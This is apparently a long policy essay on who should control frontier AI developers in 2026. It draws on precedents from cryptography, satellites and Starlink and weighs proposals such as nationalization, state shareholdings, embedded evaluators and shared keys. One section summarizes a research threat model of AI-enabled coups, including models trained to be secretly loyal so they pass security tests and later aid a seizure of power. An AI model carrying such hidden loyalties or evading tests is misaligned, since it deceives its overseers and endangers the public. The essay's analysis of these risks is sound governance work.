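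In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had independently found flaws in codes that help keep the internet secure. Both said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, wouldn't publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the flaws didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected codes, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is.

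The statement didn't mention a request to pause, and it defended the research. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American labs aren't the only ones doing this work. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The government's account is less clear. On December 8, the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA's statement could be true even if it made such a request, since it might not consider limits on one research subject a slowdown of AI.

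Nobody has published a legal basis for a compulsory pause. An export order like the one in June wouldn't obviously stop American employees from doing mathematics. A secrecy order on a patent application wouldn't help if the companies never applied for one. The government may not have needed a law, because the companies had their own reasons to keep a dangerous discovery secret, and both companies had recently seen how suddenly officials could restrict a model.

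In some ways, the NSA is in a stronger position than it was in 1977, when a professor could make a major discovery with pen and paper and present it at a conference. The 2026 discoveries came from unreleased models that only a few companies have, and those companies want good relations with the government. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is right, voluntary review has gone much further with AI than it did with academic papers.

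The NSA's advantage depends on other countries not catching up. A mathematical method is even easier to copy than a model's weights, and someone with a different model might discover the method independently.

### Satellite images

For decades, the US government held nearly all the detailed pictures taken by American satellites. A 1992 law made it easier for private companies to get licences for imaging satellites. In 1994, President Clinton allowed them to sell pictures detailed enough to show objects about a metre across, but the government kept the power, known as shutter control, to order a company to stop photographing an area or distributing the pictures in a crisis.

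When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, Space Imaging was the only American company selling such detailed images. Instead of using shutter control, officials paid the company about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the area. News organisations would probably have challenged a ban in court as a restriction on free speech. The purchase kept the pictures from the press and the enemy without an order that anyone could challenge, and the company made money from it.

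Foreign competition gradually weakened the government's position. A 1990s law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies. The limit was two metres for years, but the government reduced it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign suppliers had caught up.

The government applied the same principle to its licensing rules that year. American satellites that are no more capable than foreign ones now face few special restrictions, and the government has kept shutter control only for more advanced systems. Officials had accepted that it made little sense to stop an American company from selling a picture that anyone could buy in Europe.

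Being a large customer gave the government another kind of power. In 2010, it agreed to spend up to $7.3 billion over ten years on satellite images from two companies, GeoEye and DigitalGlobe. When it cut GeoEye's funding two years later, the companies merged. In March 2025, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a US government system that supplied commercial satellite images, then restored it within days. A private company, Maxar, owned the satellites, but the government controlled the accounts.

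### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access almost anywhere. The company sent terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on them. The terminals belonged to Ukraine or its donors, but SpaceX ran the network and decided where it worked.

In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones tried to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink wasn't available. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk originally reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the service there. Musk said it had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine during a September 2022 counteroffensive,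 disconnecting soldiers near Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even on Musk's account, a private citizen decided whether an army could carry out an attack. The US Department of War feared the same from Anthropic. But SpaceX could enforce that decision because Starlink terminals don't work without its satellites, whereas the department's copy of Claude could run on military networks without Anthropic.

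The US government had legal means to intervene. A successor to the old radio laws lets the president close or take control of radio stations during a war or national emergency, and it arguably covers satellites that an American company operates. The Pentagon instead signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023 to provide Starlink to Ukraine. It has also bought Starshield, SpaceX's government version of the service. These contracts gave officials more say over the service, but the government still needed SpaceX to run it.

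In February 2026, SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government to limit Starlink in Ukraine to approved terminals. This helped Ukraine by cutting off many terminals that Russian troops had been using.

### What went with state control

| | Railways, telephones and radio | Nuclear energy | Cryptography | Satellites | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mostly private | Public | Mostly public until the 1970s, then academic and private | Public, then private under licence | Mostly private, building on publicly funded research |
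| Ease of copying | Networks very hard, patented designs easier | Material very hard, knowledge easier | Very easy | Hard | Weights very easy, datacenters hard |
| Scarcity of facilities | High | Very high | Low | High | High for training and mass service, low for small private use |
| State's share of demand | Small for telephones, large for radio | Almost all at first, small for electricity | Large at first, then small | Large for detailed images, smaller for internet service | Small so far |
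| Other suppliers | Few; British Marconi in radio | None at first, then other states | Many by the 1990s | More for images by 2020, few for Starlink | Several American developers, and Chinese open-weight models |
| How it ended | Owners got their property back; the Navy gained influence over RCA | Private ownership under strict licensing | Strong encryption spread worldwide | Private ownership, with limits on the most advanced imaging | Undecided |

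State control lasted where facilities were scarce and the technology was hard to copy. The government could lock up fissile material and license reactors for decades, but it couldn't stop people from sharing the encryption program PGP or an article about hydrogen bombs. AI has components of both kinds. A government can find and license a large datacenter much as it can a reactor, but once model weights are public, they spread more like PGP.

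For many years, the government kept ownership of what it had paid to create, but it returned the private property it had taken in wartime. If that pattern holds, a wartime takeover of an AI company might be temporary, though even a short one could do lasting damage if the researchers left.

Being a major customer helped the government get cooperation on satellite images without giving orders, but it didn't guarantee obedience, as the Navy found with RCA. The US military is a small customer of Anthropic's by comparison. Its 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is less than Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX for one week of computing.

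Restricting a technology at home achieves less when foreign suppliers also offer it, and the US government relaxed its rules on encryption and satellite images for that reason. The government also has less need to take anything over if it can buy from another domestic company that accepts its terms. In 2026, for example, other American developers were willing to sell the Department of War AI without Anthropic's two bans.

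The United States may have a larger lead in AI than it had in encryption. In June, Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quoted a comparison that put China probably about a year behind and suggested that the lead could become unassailable if AI systems began to improve themselves. But by December, China's best open-weight model was much less than a year behind. If the gap stays small, the government will find it easier to control the newest models than abilities that were new a few months earlier.

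### Why four cases can't prove a rule

Grogan's claim covers every important dual-use technology, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. Encryption seems to be an exception if "government authority" means deciding who can have the technology, since Grogan acknowledges that encryption spread "beyond regulatory reach". A defender could answer that the NSA still decides which codes protect military secrets, but that supports only a narrower claim about military secrets, from which an AI company can learn very little about who will control its commercial models.

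The encryption case is consistent with the weaker claim that most such technologies come under state control, but these histories can't establish that either. People remember nuclear energy and cryptography as dual-use technologies partly because governments fought so hard to control them. A fair test would start with a list of technologies that changed military power, chosen without regard to how governments responded. The list would have to include technologies such as the machine gun, which private companies sold to many countries, and the small commercial drones that both sides have used in Ukraine.

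Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. Even if each of the table's five features were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and four technologies can show at most four. Nuclear material was publicly developed, hard to copy and made in very few places, so its history can't show which of these mattered most.

The four cases are also not independent, because they all concern the United States, whose officials often reused earlier laws and methods. The president's emergency power over radio dates to a 1912 law, and the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic in June are part of the same system that once restricted encryption. A different country, or the United States in a major war, might act quite differently.

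## Who should have the last word: the competing positions

The history of other technologies can't settle who ought to control AI. As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head in February 2026, Castro (2026) asked in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* whether the executive branch, private companies or Congress should set the limits on military AI. Other writers want the public to own the developers, or want to divide control so that nobody acting alone could misuse a model.

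### Elected officials and the use of force

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks companies should follow the elected government's decisions about military technology, whoever is president. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his warning that executives would otherwise have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Anduril works for the US military, so Luckey has a business reason to take the military's side.

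But Luckey also has a good argument about vague contract terms. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, as the podcast host Wiblin (2026) explains in a reply to Luckey. If the supplier has a say in those decisions, a private company is helping to make military policy. The America First Policy Institute likewise argues, in Washington Reporter's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem*, that only people accountable to the public should have this power.

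Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his argument more on power than on democracy, so unlike Luckey's, it would apply just as well to a dictatorship. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argues that if the comparison is right, no government could tolerate a company that used AI to build power independent of the state. The company would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove its leader. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Thompson at length in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* and reluctantly agrees. He points out that Americans can own guns but not nuclear bombs, because a state has to keep a monopoly on force.

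Dean Ball, whom Smith also quotes, accepts that private firms probably shouldn't set policy for the military, but he objects to how the department punished Anthropic. It could have cancelled the contract and said why. Instead it threatened Anthropic's business, which Ball considers an attack on private property. Wiblin adds that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments do to accepting it. Wiblin argued in March that if officials really thought AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would be making rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. That point became weaker in June, when the government also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

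Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies limit how the armed forces use their products as favoured giving the armed forces unrestricted use. The question was about military use, so the answers are weak evidence on whether Americans want the government to own AI companies.

Supporters of the government can reply that they object to a company that sells and then sets conditions, not to one that declines to sell. In practice this distinction is hard to draw. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contract contains the same safeguards. Luckey thinks a more tactful negotiator could probably have got something equivalent to Anthropic's policies.

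A developer's refusal amounts to a veto only if the government can't get the technology elsewhere, and in 2026 it could. If one developer got far ahead of the others, its refusal might decide whether the military had a capability at all, and Thompson's argument would be much stronger.

It also matters which elected officials decide. According to Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy*, Hegseth said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should determine how the military acts. But Congress never passed a law requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use". Amodei wanted Congress to settle the matter, though he complained that it "doesn't move fast". A company that defied a law would have a much weaker case than one that rejected a department's contract terms.

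Of the five powers, this position would give the state unrestricted use of the models it buys. If the models' trained-in refusals prevented some uses, the state would also need the power to change those refusals.

### Private refusal and AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways a small group might seize power:

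- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal, so that they passed the military's security tests and later helped with a coup.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy until nobody could stop them.

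If AI replaces soldiers, the developer may be one of the few parties still able to say no. It could refuse to remove a model's restrictions, or train the model to refuse plainly illegal orders. Training is the better safeguard because it works even when the developer can't see what the customer is doing. Wiblin suggests a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor.

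*Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls Amodei's stance "primarily posturing" and suggests that the good publicity may have been worth more to Anthropic than the lost contracts. It points out that the Pentagon could manage even if every large company refused, because it has already deployed dozens of open-weight models.

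Whether refusal works depends on the Pentagon's alternatives, not on Anthropic's motives. One company's refusal may only delay a determined government. But delay can give courts, legislators and the press time to react, and a ruler who has to replace a leading model with a weaker one may be less confident of success. This protection shrinks as open models improve.

The coup argument also applies to powerful companies. Obedient machines would remove an obstacle for a president, who already commands an army. A chief executive controls the model's training and, despite having no army, could plant a secret loyalty in the model before the government received it. Smith imagines a future in which a few AI executives rule as warlords and governments are reduced to "legacy" organisations. Private refusal is therefore a safeguard only while several developers compete and none is too close to the government.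 The most dangerous arrangement might be an alliance between a president and a single developer, which would combine an army with control of the training.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to increase their oversight and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to install their own allies at AI companies. That risk is a good reason to have several overseers who answer to different people.

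People outside the leading AI companies might also become dangerous. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos reach other developers and then open models, fewer people will be needed to cause serious political disruption. Dividing control of the leading companies wouldn't prevent that.

### Public ownership

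In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that if investors lose faith and the two companies collapse, the government should take them into public ownership and keep their staff and technology working for the public. They suspect the companies will never be sustainably profitable, because frontier models are expensive, lose their lead within months and are hard to tell apart from free competitors.

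Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. Research and product development would go to something like a national laboratory, which Congress would oversee. The datacenters would become a service like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Public laboratories could publish how their models work, refuse advertising and stop duplicating each other's expensive training runs. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

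This plan avoids one of the largest obstacles to nationalization, the purchase price, because a failed company would be cheap to buy. Keeping the staff might be harder. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let unhappy researchers leave. They argue that the remaining private labs might not be able to pay much more after a crash. But foreign companies might, and the plan's success would depend on the people who could most easily leave.

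Their condition also weakens the plan as a way to control AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed because open models were nearly as good, buying them would give the government little power over how everyone else used AI. The purchase might still provide a good public service.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over AI companies whether or not they fail, and to pay their owners nothing. Some readers had thought an earlier version of the argument called for a bailout, partly because France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and says the people have to prevail over a handful of executives who control "a weapon of mass destruction". As evidence, Ackerman cites researchers who keep building AI while saying it might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,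 for example, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%.

If the risk is anywhere near that high, it's reasonable to doubt that a few companies should decide whether to take it. But Ackerman's method has serious legal problems. The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman calls a possible "lever of victory", no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A supporter could answer that Congress might restore the power and that the compensation could be small, but it couldn't lawfully be zero unless the property was worthless.

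Public ownership also wouldn't make AI safe by itself. The government might race against China as recklessly as companies race against each other. A president who controlled both the army and the best models would have much of the power that Davidson and colleagues fear. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent this, but Congress would have to supervise the laboratories more closely than it has supervised AI so far.

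In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both proposals and what he calls "soft" nationalization, such as government shareholdings. He describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. Under government ownership, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and politically connected companies would have an advantage. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

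Thierer's argument is persuasive about products, since a government agency would probably have been slower to find out that businesses wanted AI systems that write code. The argument is less persuasive about military force or catastrophic accidents, because competition doesn't make a company pay for all the damage a disaster does to other people. Thierer can reply that general rules would cover those cases without public ownership. The companies would then keep all five powers, subject to the law, so a lot would depend on whether Congress passed good rules in time.

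### A share of the profits or a share of the control

In the summer of 2026, several politicians and executives proposed that the public own part of the AI companies. OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to CNN's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). Under the proposal, other American developers would give similar stakes, and the shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reports that the stake under discussion ranges from 1% to 5% and that OpenAI would donate the shares rather than sell them.

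Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking much more, with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A public fund would hold the shares and use them to vote and appoint directors. Three days after Sanders announced the bill, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that morning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

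The US government has already taken a stake in a chipmaker, acquiring 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. In return for the shares, officials paid Intel promised grant money early and released it from many of its obligations to build factories. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, explains that the CHIPS Act, which pays companies to make chips in the United States, neither authorises the government to take shares nor forbids it. He thinks the deal probably complied with the wording of the Act but went against its spirit.

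The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency acquire a company to act as an arm of the government only if Congress specifically authorises it. Harrell expects the government to argue that the law doesn't cover a minority stake like the one it took in Intel. The Intel deal is also hard to challenge, because a company that has agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to sue. Harrell expects that somebody would eventually sue if officials made a habit of demanding shares in return for contracts or permits.

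OpenAI's proposal would need a different legal basis from the Intel deal, which used money Congress provided for chips. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal with AI companies would probably require an act of Congress.

Shares without votes would give the government no direct control over any of the five powers. Even with votes, a 5% stake would give it little influence if the other shareholders disagreed. The promises Anthropic made in June to get Fable 5 back online gave officials more influence over its models than 5% of its shares would have.

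A golden share gives a government a say in a company's decisions without ordinary ownership. The Trump administration got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. Harrell reports that the government now has a say if U.S. Steel wants to move abroad, cut planned investment or relocate jobs. A golden share in an AI developer could cover the release of new models or the sale of weights. But the government got its U.S. Steel share through a security review of a foreign takeover, so it couldn't demand one in the same way from a developer that no foreign buyer was acquiring.

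| Proposal | What the state would get | What the owners would get | Which powers would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Failed companies | Little | All five, divided between a national laboratory and public datacenter operators |
| Ackerman | The companies, failed or not | Nothing | All five, to the federal government |
| Senator Sanders | Shares from a 50% tax, with votes and directors | The rest of the company | None directly, but a public fund could strongly influence all five |
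| OpenAI | Up to 5% of the shares | The rest of the company | None |
| A golden share | A say in listed decisions | The company and its profits | Only those the agreement lists, shared with the company |

The main objection to the government holding a stake in a developer like OpenAI is that it might make the government a worse regulator. If restricting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to hold back a release. If the fund held stakes in every developer, as OpenAI suggests, officials would have less reason to favour one company but would still have a reason to favour the industry.

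Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. Altman says the public should share in the gains from AI. He also wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". If the goal is to share the money, an ordinary tax would do it without making the regulator a shareholder. A fund, however, would gain automatically if the companies' value soared, as Intel's did after the government bought in.

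None of these plans for AI companies has become law. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expects some large public pension plans to profit from the boom long before any national fund does.

### The forecast of soft nationalization

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would take control of AI without buying the companies, starting with mild measures and adding stronger ones as its security concerns grew. They called this soft nationalization and listed 13 groups of measures, from reporting rules to government management. They thought full nationalization was unlikely because the companies were worth too much, lawsuits would follow, and American policymakers believed in private competition. They also argued that the government mostly wanted to control AI with military or security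 uses, which it could do without owning anything.

Events by December 2026 fit the general picture fairly well.

| Kind of measure | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A voluntary review of new models, which officials hinted they could enforce |
| Limits on customers and releases | The June export order, and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 |
| Control of research | A reported request to pause work on breaking encryption |
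| Limits on staff | Anthropic's foreign employees temporarily needed a licence to use two models |
| Government shareholding | Talks with OpenAI, but no deal |
| Full nationalization | Nothing |

Some details fit less well. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to avoid measures that held back American AI research, but it took one of the country's best models offline for more than two weeks. The pressure also hasn't grown steadily. Commerce lifted its order, and the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by trying to get rid of Claude rather than take it over.

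The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Its measures range from ordinary regulation to near-complete control, so almost any government action on AI would support it. The claim that full nationalization is a last resort is easier to test. Critics replied at the time that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome the legal and financial obstacles. Two years without a takeover are some evidence for Cheng and Katzke's claim, but no official has yet acted as though superintelligence were about to arrive.

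### Evaluators, courts and shared keys

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a form of divided control. It says that democratic governments, rather than private companies, must ultimately set the rules. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would examine the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. Independent assessors certified by the centre would also periodically inspect developers, including the models they use only internally.

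Under OpenAI's proposal, the testing centre couldn't block a model. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded and make the final decision, so OpenAI would have the last word on its own models. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI argues that the centre still needs staff, money and credibility, and that several evaluators are better than one gatekeeper. That is a fair argument against giving a weak agency a veto now, but it doesn't rule out giving the agency one once it is well staffed.

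Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that set the scope of each group's work. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

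Of the five powers, embedded evaluators gain only the use of the system, and only to test it. They can tell the public what the developer does with the other four. This could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was and outsiders had little way to judge. Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners represent an agency that can give the bank orders, while the METR staff are there because the company agreed to have them. A law requiring access would make them harder to remove if they found something embarrassing.

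Courts have more authority, but they don't always act in time. Lin temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations about a month after Hegseth announced it, but her final ruling didn't come until August. Commerce lifted its export order before any judge considered whether it was legal. Anthropic's draft bill would give courts some of the power to stop a model. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could leave a dangerous model running during the court case.

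A more ambitious approach would require several parties to agree before anyone could use a model in certain ways. Cryptographers can divide a key among five holders so that any three can use it together. A developer could encrypt the weights of its most capable model with such a key, keep one share, and give the others to the datacenter operator, a court, a congressional committee and an independent evaluator. At least three holders would have to conspire to load a secretly altered version, and any three could block an update by refusing to use their shares.

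If the rule required four of the five, misuse would be harder, but two holders could block an update. More generally, if a key has *n* holders and *k* must agree, misuse takes *k* conspirators and obstruction takes *n* − *k* + 1. No choice of *k* makes both difficult. The holders must also be independent. Under a three-of-five rule, a president who had appointed three of them would have full control and could claim that the system had approved every decision.

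The five powers could have different approval rules. Changing a model's loyalties or copying its weights might need four approvals, because mistakes could be permanent. Any two holders might be able to stop the model, since it could be restarted later. Ordinary use would need no approval, because otherwise the Oregon insurer would have to wait for a committee each time it used the model to summarise a claim.

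Shared keys would protect only copies that were still encrypted. Anyone who already had readable weights and enough chips could ignore the other key holders, so the developer would have to give up its own unrestricted copy. That would be a lot to ask of a company that has spent billions of dollars on training, and it would slow the company's research.

The military would also object, because it didn't want one company to be able to interfere with an operation, and this arrangement could give that power to several parties. A possible compromise would require these parties' agreement before the military installs or changes a model, but leave commanders free to use it within the law. The other parties would still have to trust the military to obey the law once the model was running.
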